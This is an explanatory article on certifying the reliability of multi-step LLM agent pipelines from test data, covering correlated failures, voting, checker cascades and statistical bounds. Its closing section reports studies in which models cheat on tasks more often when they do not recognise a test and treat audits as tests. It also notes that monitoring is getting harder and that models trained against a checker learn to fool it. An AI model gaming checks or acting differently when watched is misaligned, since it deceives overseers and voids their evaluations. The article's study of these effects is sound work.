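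Aksu also converts n votes with correlation ρ into an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes varies about as much with a thousand votes as it would with ten independent ones. The effective number doesn't measure how often the majority is right. If every request has at least a 60% chance of success, the majority of a large enough vote will be right on all of them, whatever the correlation.

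Running each request twice reveals p and ρ, but not how much voting will help. Suppose one system always succeeds on half of its requests and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Another always fails on one request in 17 and succeeds 85% of the time on the others. Both succeed 80% of the time overall, and twice in a row 68% of the time. But with enough votes, the first system approaches 100% accuracy and the second only 94%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the exact range of vote accuracies consistent with two runs per request.

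### "At least one of k" and "all k"

In agent testing, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k matters when a reliable check can pick out a success, while pass^k matters when the same task comes up repeatedly and has to work every time.

The average success rate p is not enough to calculate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or the chance that all k succeed, unless all tasks are equally hard. The average of kth powers is at least the kth power of the average, so the average of r(x)ᵏ is at least pᵏ, and the average of (1 − r(x))ᵏ is at least (1 − p)ᵏ. Putting p into the formulas for independent attempts therefore overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance that all k succeed. To avoid this, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates 1 − (1 − r(x))ᵏ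 for each problem and then averages the results.

*Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on banking work, with each model attempting 25 tasks eight times. The published counts imply that an Opus model passed about 42% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed at least once on 98.7% of tasks and all eight times on 0.1%. It actually failed eight tasks every time and passed six every time, so it passed at least once on 68% of tasks and all eight times on 24%. A Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus, but passed none all eight times. With retries and a good check, Gemini would therefore complete more tasks, while Opus is the safer choice for the six it passed every time.

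Testers can estimate pass^k from n runs of a task by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. A simpler estimate raises the observed success rate to the power k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as drawing runs with replacement. This simpler estimate is too high on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, its average estimate of pass^2 from two runs is 37.5%, while the correct value is 25%. More runs reduce the error, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 for each of its 507 business tasks.

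### Two copies of one model

In their main experiment, from August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether using a different model for the second of two agents weakens the link between the agents' failures. They ran 18,000 missions in which the second agent worked from the first one's output. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the results.

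Two copies of mistral-small-24b both failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed, or 90.0%. The first copy failed on 39.4% of all missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of all missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

The last column of the table gives the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio would be 1 if the failures were independent.

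| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different vendor) | 36.9% | 79.5% | 107 |

Changing the model clearly weakened the association, though it remained strong. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference. The researchers had predicted that dependence would fall at both stages, and they report the second result as a failed prediction. The share of joint failures is lower for a different model from the same vendor than for one from a different vendor, but this is because ministral-8b is a weaker model that often fails alone. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in failure rate. The researchers decided to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the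 data, although the measure they had registered also fell from the same-model to the different-vendor condition.

In a handoff, a bad output from the first agent can cause the second to fail, so shared weaknesses may not explain all of the association between their failures. In a smaller secondary test, three agents worked on the same mission without seeing one another's answers. Two copies of mistral-small-24b still failed together on about 83% of the missions on which either failed. The researchers also kept one such pair the same while changing the third agent's model. The association between the pair's failures did not change detectably, so it is unlikely that some other difference between the runs produced the main result.

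The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Mistral-small-24b is a fairly small model that failed more than a third of these missions, and the researchers limited every answer to 160 tokens. They tried one replacement from the same vendor and one from another, so the null result is weak evidence about vendors in general. The replacements also differed in ability, and the design cannot separate the effect of ability from the effects of other differences between models. A stronger first agent, grok-4.5, failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33. This is consistent with a strong association, but 33 failures are too few to measure its strength.

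### Opposite errors in series and redundant systems

The same paper's theorem shows that multiplying two agents' reliabilities underestimates the reliability of a pipeline in which both must succeed. The two copies of mistral-small-24b succeeded together far more often than the product predicts. The paper's introduction contains the opposite warning, that the product overstates a pipeline's reliability.

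Multiplying probabilities as if the agents were independent overstates reliability when only one agent needs to succeed. For the same two agents, this method predicts at least one success on 85.4% of missions. The actual figure was 63.7%, barely more than the 60.6% that the first agent achieved alone. Even this small gain would require a perfect way to choose between their answers.

### What different models add

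Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested combinations on a larger scale, with up to 67 models from 21 providers. A vote or router that chooses among the models' answers cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

On 330 mathematics problems, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time. At least one of the 67 models was right on 94.8% of the problems, and all of them failed on the other 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the joint failure rate of three or more models, for the same reason that pairwise tests missed the dependence among the three coin-toss requirements. A few problems that every model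 gets wrong hardly affect the pairwise correlations, but they limit how often at least one model in a large group is right.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a group of models look more redundant than it would be on open-ended work. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. There were ten questions that no model answered correctly in the open version, but essentially none in the multiple-choice version. With dozens of models and only a few options, some model is likely to pick the right one by luck.

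Even when one of the models gives the right answer, the system still has to select it. Chen trained several routers to predict which of 15 models would answer a question correctly, and none did reliably better than always using the best model. On harder questions, majority votes among three models of unequal quality scored about 10 percentage points below the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

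Diversity did help among models of similar quality. Three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples.

### Independent checkers in sequence

Many systems use a checker, such as a second model call that accepts or rejects an answer. Suppose the order finder is right on 9,700 of 10,000 requests, and a checker accepts 90% of right orders and 20% of wrong ones. The checker accepts 8,730 right orders and 60 wrong ones, so 99.3% of accepted orders are right.

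Let s be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Aksu's odds law states that acceptance multiplies these odds by s/f:

odds after acceptance = odds before × s/f

Here, multiplying the initial odds of 9,700/300 (about 32.3) by s/f = 4.5 gives 145.5, which equals 8,730/60. If k checkers make independent errors on right answers and on wrong ones, together they multiply the odds by (s/f)ᵏ. In Aksu's example, a model that is right 55% of the time reaches 95.1% on answers that pass two checkers with s/f = 4, and 99.92% on answers that pass five.

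The gain is large enough to support long chains. A chain of 100 steps is entirely right with probability 0.99 if each step fails at most once in 10,000 times. Five independent checkers with s/f = 4.5 can bring a step that starts at 95% to that level. However, all five accept a right answer only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the system must often retry or pass the work to a person.

Retrying can undo the benefit of a checker. Suppose the order finder is gift-blind and 300 of the 10,000 requests concern gifts. If the program retries every rejected request until the checker accepts an order, it eventually accepts the right order for all 9,700 ordinary requests and a wrong one for all 300 gifts. Reliability is then 97%, the same as without a checker. The same procedure does reach 99.3% with the erratic finder, because each retry is a new chance to find the right order. Limiting retries preserves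 part of the gain for the gift-blind finder, because most gift requests then end in rejection and can go to staff.

### Checkers that share a blind spot

Independent checkers are hard to obtain if they are copies of one model. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Let f now vary from one wrong answer to the next. The probability that k checkers all accept a wrong answer is the average of fᵏ, which is at least the k-th power of the average f. If the checkers never reject a right answer and the original answer is right with probability p, an accepted answer is right with probability

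p/(p + (1 − p) × average of fᵏ)

Each checker removes the errors that are easy to spot, so the errors that reach the next checker are harder to catch. In Han's main example, half of the original answers are right, a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two checkers' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checkers | Accepted answers right, if checkers are independent | Accepted answers right, at correlation 0.3 |
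|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Each added checker eventually divides the failure rate by a constant factor if the checkers are independent. Correlated checkers reduce the failure rate more slowly, as a power of their number, so doubling the number of checkers cuts it to roughly a third.

If some errors get past every checker, reliability has a ceiling below 100%. Suppose every copy of the checking model accepts the same 30 of the shop's 300 wrong orders. Those 30 are still accepted however many copies the shop adds, so at most 9,700 of the 9,730 accepted orders, or 99.7%, are right.

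Extra checkers can make accepted answers less reliable. For example, each checker might accept each of 100 right answers 80% of the time, while every checker accepts the same ten of 100 wrong answers and rejects the other 90. After one checker, about 80 right answers and ten wrong ones would remain, so 89% would be right. After ten checkers, about 11 right answers and the same ten wrong ones would remain, so only 52% would be right. In Han's less extreme example, reliability rises from 69% with one checker to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with 20.

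Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not describe real checkers. As evidence of strong blind spots, the paper cites a 2025 experiment by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they could catch the same errors when someone else presented them. Testers should therefore measure a checker on mistakes that the system's own model makes, not on invented errors.

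Two verdicts on each of those mistakes are enough to estimate the correlation, but the ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one checker that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepted each answer in that tenth 97% of the time. Only the second would eventually reject every wrong answer if repeated enough times. The two checkers could barely be told apart with five verdicts per answer, but 50 were enough.

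Han recommends using different kinds of checks instead of copies of the same one, such as another model family or a tool that runs the code. Aksu adds that a checker must also remain reliable when a model has learned to pass it. Training a model to pass a checker can teach it to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts. A proof checker such as Rocq avoids this problem because it rejects wrong proofs however the model found them.

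### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used repeated attempts to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

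For each move, MAKER called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same rival. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The odds of a right choice are the odds of a single right vote raised to the power k, where k is the required lead in votes. If a single vote is wrong once in 1,000 times, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of any error in the whole task to about 0.1%. If a single vote is wrong once in 100 times, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of a perfect solution, but a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

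MAKER could vote on each move because moves are short and two answers can be checked for an exact match. Voting on complete solutions would have been useless, because practically no single attempt would have got every move right. The prompt also supplied the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so no call had to make a plan or read a long history, and the model's error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

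The formula also holds only if errors do not concentrate on particular moves. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. This rules out a strong correlation, but at about one error in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could easily miss a few unusually difficult moves among a million.

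The full run did contain such moves. If all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. It fell when they discarded those answers and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused and circular, so discarding them made the remaining errors rarer and less concentrated.

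One move still took 18 votes to decide. The model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a stack, and the right answer won only because it was somewhat more common than the wrong ones. If the misreading had been more common than the right answer on that move, extra votes would have made the wrong choice more likely to win, and the whole solution would have failed.

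## How can a bound for a whole chain be certified from tests?

The refund assistant's guarantees, such as 0.97 for the order finder, have to come from tests on a limited number of requests. A bound for the whole chain must therefore allow for the possibility that the tests, by chance, made a step look more reliable than it is, as well as for the ways failures can combine.

### The exact bound for one step

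In the earlier test, the order finder failed on 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn requests. If its true failure rate were 2.9%, a sample would contain 20 or fewer failures only about 5% of the time, and at higher failure rates this would be rarer still. The testers therefore use 2.9% as the upper limit and report with 95% confidence that the finder is at least 97.1% reliable. This limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid for any sample size.

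The calculation is simpler when no run fails. A step with failure rate ε gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If α is the risk of a false bound that the testers accept, they need (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α, which for small ε means

n ≈ ln(1/α)/ε

Dividing the failure allowance ε by ten therefore takes ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% (reducing α from 5% to 0.5%) takes less than twice as many.

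Combining step bounds that each hold at 95% confidence gives a chain bound with less than 95% confidence. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false bound, all 20 bounds hold only 36% of the time. Testers can use the union bound to keep the overall risk within 5% by dividing that 5% among the steps. Each of the shop's two steps then gets 2.5%. This raises the order finder's upper limit from 2.9% to about 3.1%, and the shop just misses its guarantee of 0.97.

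### Testing a 20-step chain

Suppose the shop wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that a 20-step chain succeeds at least 95% of the time. An end-to-end test needs 59 runs without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

If the testers check each step separately and use the union bound, each step gets one-twentieth of the failure allowance (0.05/20 = 0.0025) and one-twentieth of the risk, so it needs 2,394 runs without a failure. Dividing the failure allowance by 20 multiplies the number of runs by about 20, and dividing the risk by 20 doubles that number. Multiplying the steps' reliabilities instead of adding their failure allowances reduces the number only to 2,337.

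| Test, with no failures seen | Runs | Steps executed in total |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | 59 of the whole chain | 1,180 |
| Each step separately, with the union bound | 2,394 of each step | 47,880 |
| Each step separately, with all results judged together | 59 of each step | 1,180 |

The last row shows that certifying every step individually accounts for many of the required runs. If the product of the steps' reliabilities is at most 0.95, the probability that 59 independent tests of every step all succeed is at most 0.95⁵⁹. So 59 runs per step without a failure are enough to certify the chain, provided that each step is tested on the inputs it would receive after correct earlier steps, in realistic proportions. But these tests alone would certify each step only at 95%, whereas 2,394 runs per step certify each at 99.75%.

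Good systems can easily fail these tests. Suppose each step fails once in 2,000 runs, so that the chain is 99% reliable. The chain would complete 59 end-to-end runs without a failure only 55% of the time. In 47,880 separate runs of individual steps, about 24 would fail on average, so testers would almost never see zero failures and would need even more runs to compensate.

Testers can make a good chain more likely to pass by deciding in advance to allow some failures. A test that allows at most one failure in 93 end-to-end runs gives the same guarantee, as does one that allows at most two in 124. The 99% reliable chain passes the first test about 76% of the time and the second about 87% of the time.

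### When separate tests are worth having

Separate tests show which step needs work, and the shop can reuse them in other chains that give the step the same kinds of input. They also help when developers already know something about part of the system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines tests with proofs and manufacturers' specifications, mainly for machines such as cars and drones. The tool calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each part it tests, adds the failure allowances and multiplies the confidence levels. Multiplying the confidence levels is valid if the tests are independent.

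One example is a simulated drone that must fly along a wall without touching it. Given the specifications of its sensors and motors, a proof covers the 53% of situations with good satellite reception and light wind, so the tool can use all its simulation time on the other 47%. After eight hours, it certified the drone at 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from ordinary testing of the whole system, both at 99.9% confidence. For a car's emergency braking system, the figures were 94.59% and 91.55%. These gains depend on the manufacturers' specifications being true, and the simulated tests do not show how the machines would perform in the real world.

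Vin and colleagues add that developers need to retest only the part they change. This needs care when the guarantees are averages. If the shop repairs its gift-blind order finder, gift requests start to reach the refund step with the right order attached. The refund step has not changed, but its old test contained no such requests.

### A certificate from groups of steps

Sometimes testers have run several steps on the same tasks but never the whole chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to use such results without assuming anything about how failures depend on one another.

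Suppose three stages each succeed on 600 of 1,000 tasks, and each pair of stages succeeds together on 465. The Fréchet floor, which uses only the single rates, is 0. The pair counts give a higher floor. The first stage's 600 successes include 465 tasks on which the second stage also succeeds and 465 on which the third does. These two groups total 930, which is 330 more than 600, so they share at least 330 tasks. All three stages therefore succeed together on at least 33% of the 1,000 tasks.

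For real test data, the certificate takes four steps:

1. For each chosen group of stages, the testers count the tasks on which the whole group succeeded.
2. They put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each of these rates, dividing the overall 5% risk equally among the ends of all the intervals.
3. They list every possible pattern of success and failure, which makes 16 patterns for four stages, and treat the probability of each pattern as unknown.
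4. A linear program searches all the sets of probabilities that keep every group's rate inside its interval, and finds the lowest possible probability that all the stages succeed.

This lowest value is the certified floor. With probability at least 95%, all the intervals contain the true rates. When they do, the true probabilities are among those the program considers, so the chain's true reliability cannot be below the floor.

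Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four agents running the same model on the same 717 missions. They first used the success rates for single agents and pairs, then added the rates for groups of three.

| Rates used | Range of reliability if the rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single agents and 6 pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus 4 groups of three | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

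Adding the groups of three raised the floor by more than 16 percentage points without any new missions. The middle column shows that uncertainty about how the failures overlap was already small. Most of the gap between the floors and the true reliability comes from the limited number of missions, because the program assumes the worst combination of errors that the intervals allow. In the three-stage example, the floor is 2 × 0.465 − 0.6, so a one-point error in the pair rate moves the floor by two points.

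All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Applying the Clopper–Pearson bound directly to that count would give a floor of about 0.50, higher than either figure in the table. The linear program is therefore most useful when nobody has scored all the stages on the same tasks, for example when four teams have each tested a different set of three stages.

Every added rate takes a share of the 5% risk, which widens all the intervals. Measuring more groups could therefore lower the floor. Testers can prevent this if, from the start, they divide the risk by the largest number of rates they might use. For the ten rates here, that would reduce the floor from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

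The method assumes that the missions are independent draws. Bhardwaj and colleagues found little dependence between successive missions. When they counted the 717 missions as only 478 independent ones, the lower bound fell from 0.4116 to 0.3847.

### Why a fitted model can become more certain of a wrong answer

A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of the dependence between the stages. In a Gaussian one-factor model, one hidden quantity, such as task difficulty, makes all the stages more or less likely to succeed. Software adjusts the model until it reproduces the measured rates, then calculates how often all the stages succeed together.

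For the three stages above, the model gives 0.392. But the same single and pair rates also fit a system in which all three stages succeed on only 33.0% of tasks, exactly two succeed on 40.4%, none succeeds on 26.5%, and there are no tasks on which only one succeeds. A method that uses only these rates cannot distinguish the two systems.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated both systems, drawing 200 datasets for each sample size. For each dataset, they calculated a lower bound from the fitted model using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. A sound lower bound should be at or below the true reliability about 95% of the time.

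| Tasks in each set | Bound is true when the model fits the system | Bound is true when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

More data makes the fitted model's bound more likely to be false. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin for sampling error, but the model's estimate stays 0.062 too high. With enough data, the margin is smaller than this error and the bound is almost always false. The floor from linear programming was true in all 1,600 simulations.

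The researchers built the second system to be as unfavourable as possible, so the experiment does not show how often real agents would cause this problem. Testers can detect it by scoring the three stages on the same tasks and counting how often all three succeed.

### Stopping whenever the results look good

The 59-run test is valid only if the testers fix its length in advance. A team that starts again after every failure will eventually see 59 successes in a row, even if the chain is less than 95% reliable. Many teams do something similar when they watch results come in and release a system once the figures look good enough.

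Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem with a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the success of each run, at odds that would be fair if the chain were exactly 80% reliable. The gambler wins 25 cents for every dollar staked if the run succeeds and loses the stake if it fails. With half the money staked each time, a success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.125 and a failure halves it. At 80% reliability, the average multiplier is

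0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville proved in 1939 that in such a game the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The testers can therefore check the total after every run and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk that the certificate is false. A run of 26 successes is enough, and a chain that is 95% reliable needs roughly 40 runs on average.

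The gambler may change the stake from run to run, as long as each stake is set before the result is known. With odds that are fair at 95% reliability, a gambler who stakes everything on each run reaches $20 after 59 straight successes, but loses everything at the first failure. The ordinary 59-run test is equivalent to this strategy. Smaller stakes leave money to continue after a failure, but take longer to reach $20 if every run succeeds. Testers who don't know which stake to choose can divide the starting dollar among several strategies.

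In simulations of a system that was exactly 80% reliable, at most 4.71% of tests ever issued a certificate with any of the six stakes the researchers tried. The average time to a certificate ranged from about 15 missions to 404, which the researchers treat as evidence that a badly chosen stake delays certification. But every certificate in these simulations was false, so the times do not show how quickly a good system would pass.

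The runs need not be independent, but if the chain's average reliability is no higher than the threshold, its chance of success on the next run must also be no higher than the threshold, whatever the earlier results were. A fault that affects many runs can violate this condition. Suppose a server fault makes every run fail on half of all days, and every run succeeds on the other days. The chain is 50% reliable on average, but a one-day test for reliability above 50% would certify it half the time. Testers should therefore spread their runs over many days.

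Once issued, the certificate remains valid as a statement about the test. Later failures do not remove the evidence that the chain was once good enough, so the software by Bhardwaj and colleagues does not withdraw the certificate. They checked this with 340 failures in a row. The shop needs a separate alarm to detect whether the chain has since become worse.

### Certifying sets of answers

Conformal prediction lets a step return a set of answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. It does not measure how often the step's single answer is right. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) extends this to pipelines. For each example with known answers, the method scores how badly the right answer at each stage fits that stage's prediction, and keeps only the highest score, which is the worst fit. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the scores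 kept. On a new request, each stage returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the new request is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every order of the 1,001 cases is equally likely, its worst score has at least a 901/1,001 chance of being within the threshold. When it is, every stage's set contains the right answer. The bound holds however the stages depend on one another, because the worst score already reflects how their errors coincide.

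Kotte tested a pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. With a target of 90%, the method's coverage was 96.4%, compared with 93.4% when the union bound was used to divide the risk among the stages and 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% target. On text from Twitter and Wikipedia, coverage with separate targets was only 64.8% and 59.0%, respectively, while coverage with the other two methods was 100%.

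However, these figures measure the models' confidence, not how often the pipeline was right. The paper defines each score in this experiment as a model's uncertainty about its own top answer, without using the correct answer. The 96.4% is therefore the share of texts on which all three models were sure enough.

With a target of 80%, coverage was only 76.6%. Kotte attributes this to using a single threshold, but the theorem guarantees at least 80% however the scores are distributed. A more likely explanation is that the test texts were harder than the calibration texts, which would mean the guarantee's main assumption failed even on ordinary news text. Consistent with this, the name-finding stage, with a target of 95%, achieved 90.6% on the original division of the texts but averaged 95.0% after random reshuffling.

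A set of answers also may not be much use to the next step, since the refund step needs a single order.

### Certifying a single chain of reasoning

All these certificates concern a population of tasks. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that scores the steps of a single argument. ARES uses a second model, the entailment model, to estimate how strongly a set of premises supports a claim.

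ARES checks the claims in an argument in order. It uses the entailment model to estimate how well the given facts support the first claim, and keeps the claim as a premise with that probability. It then estimates the support for each later claim in the same way, using only the premises it has kept. ARES repeats this process many times, and a claim's score is its average support. Suppose ARES keeps the first claim 90% of the time, and the second claim has support of 0.95 with the first and 0.1 without it. The second claim's score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, which is the formula for a two-step chain with recovery.

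For m claims, the number of repetitions needed to estimate every score to within ε, except with probability δ, is

N ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

Estimating the scores of 10 claims to within 0.1 at 90% confidence takes 265 repetitions, and 20 claims take only 300. But this guarantee covers only random error from the repetitions. If the entailment model always accepts a certain mistake, more repetitions will increase confidence in that mistake, much as more data increased confidence in the fitted dependence model's wrong answer.

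ARES works best when one error leads to others. In one test argument, a step used a rule that did not exist, and the next step correctly applied a real rule to the false result. Several other methods accepted the second step, but ARES rejected it because the false result had already been discarded. On artificial arguments of this kind, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored 90.3% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The next best method scored 62.8%.

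ARES averaged 72.1% across four benchmarks, but You et al. built two of them to contain errors that spread. On the other two, ARES did about as well as the best simpler method. With a weaker entailment model, its score on one of those two fell from 70.8% to 49.8%.

### What voids a certificate

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit a certificate to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the test. Bensalem and colleagues point out that developers can keep the same contracts after a model update but must estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

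A change in the mix of requests multiplies the certified failure rate by at most K, the largest factor by which any input has become more common. Adversaries choose their requests, so no such limit applies to them. Suppose the assistant refunds too much on one request in 1,000, and customers discover the wording that causes it. They can then use that wording every time, so an average over ordinary requests no longer limits the failure rate, though a maximum refund enforced by fixed code still holds.

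Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The comparison covers only one test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, if a model behaves this differently when it suspects a test, even thousands of test runs without a failure do not bound its failure rate in real use.

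The size of this effect in other settings is largely unknown. Anthropic examined the internal states of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it now bases some test scenarios on real transcripts.

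The shop can solve this more directly by picking 59 real requests at random after the assistant has dealt with them and having staff check the refunds. The assistant cannot tell which requests staff will check, and the sample automatically reflects the mix of requests in the period it comes from. However, any mistakes will already have affected customers.

Random checks are also insufficient where a single failure could do serious harm. In those cases, developers often use a second model to monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it in time. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.
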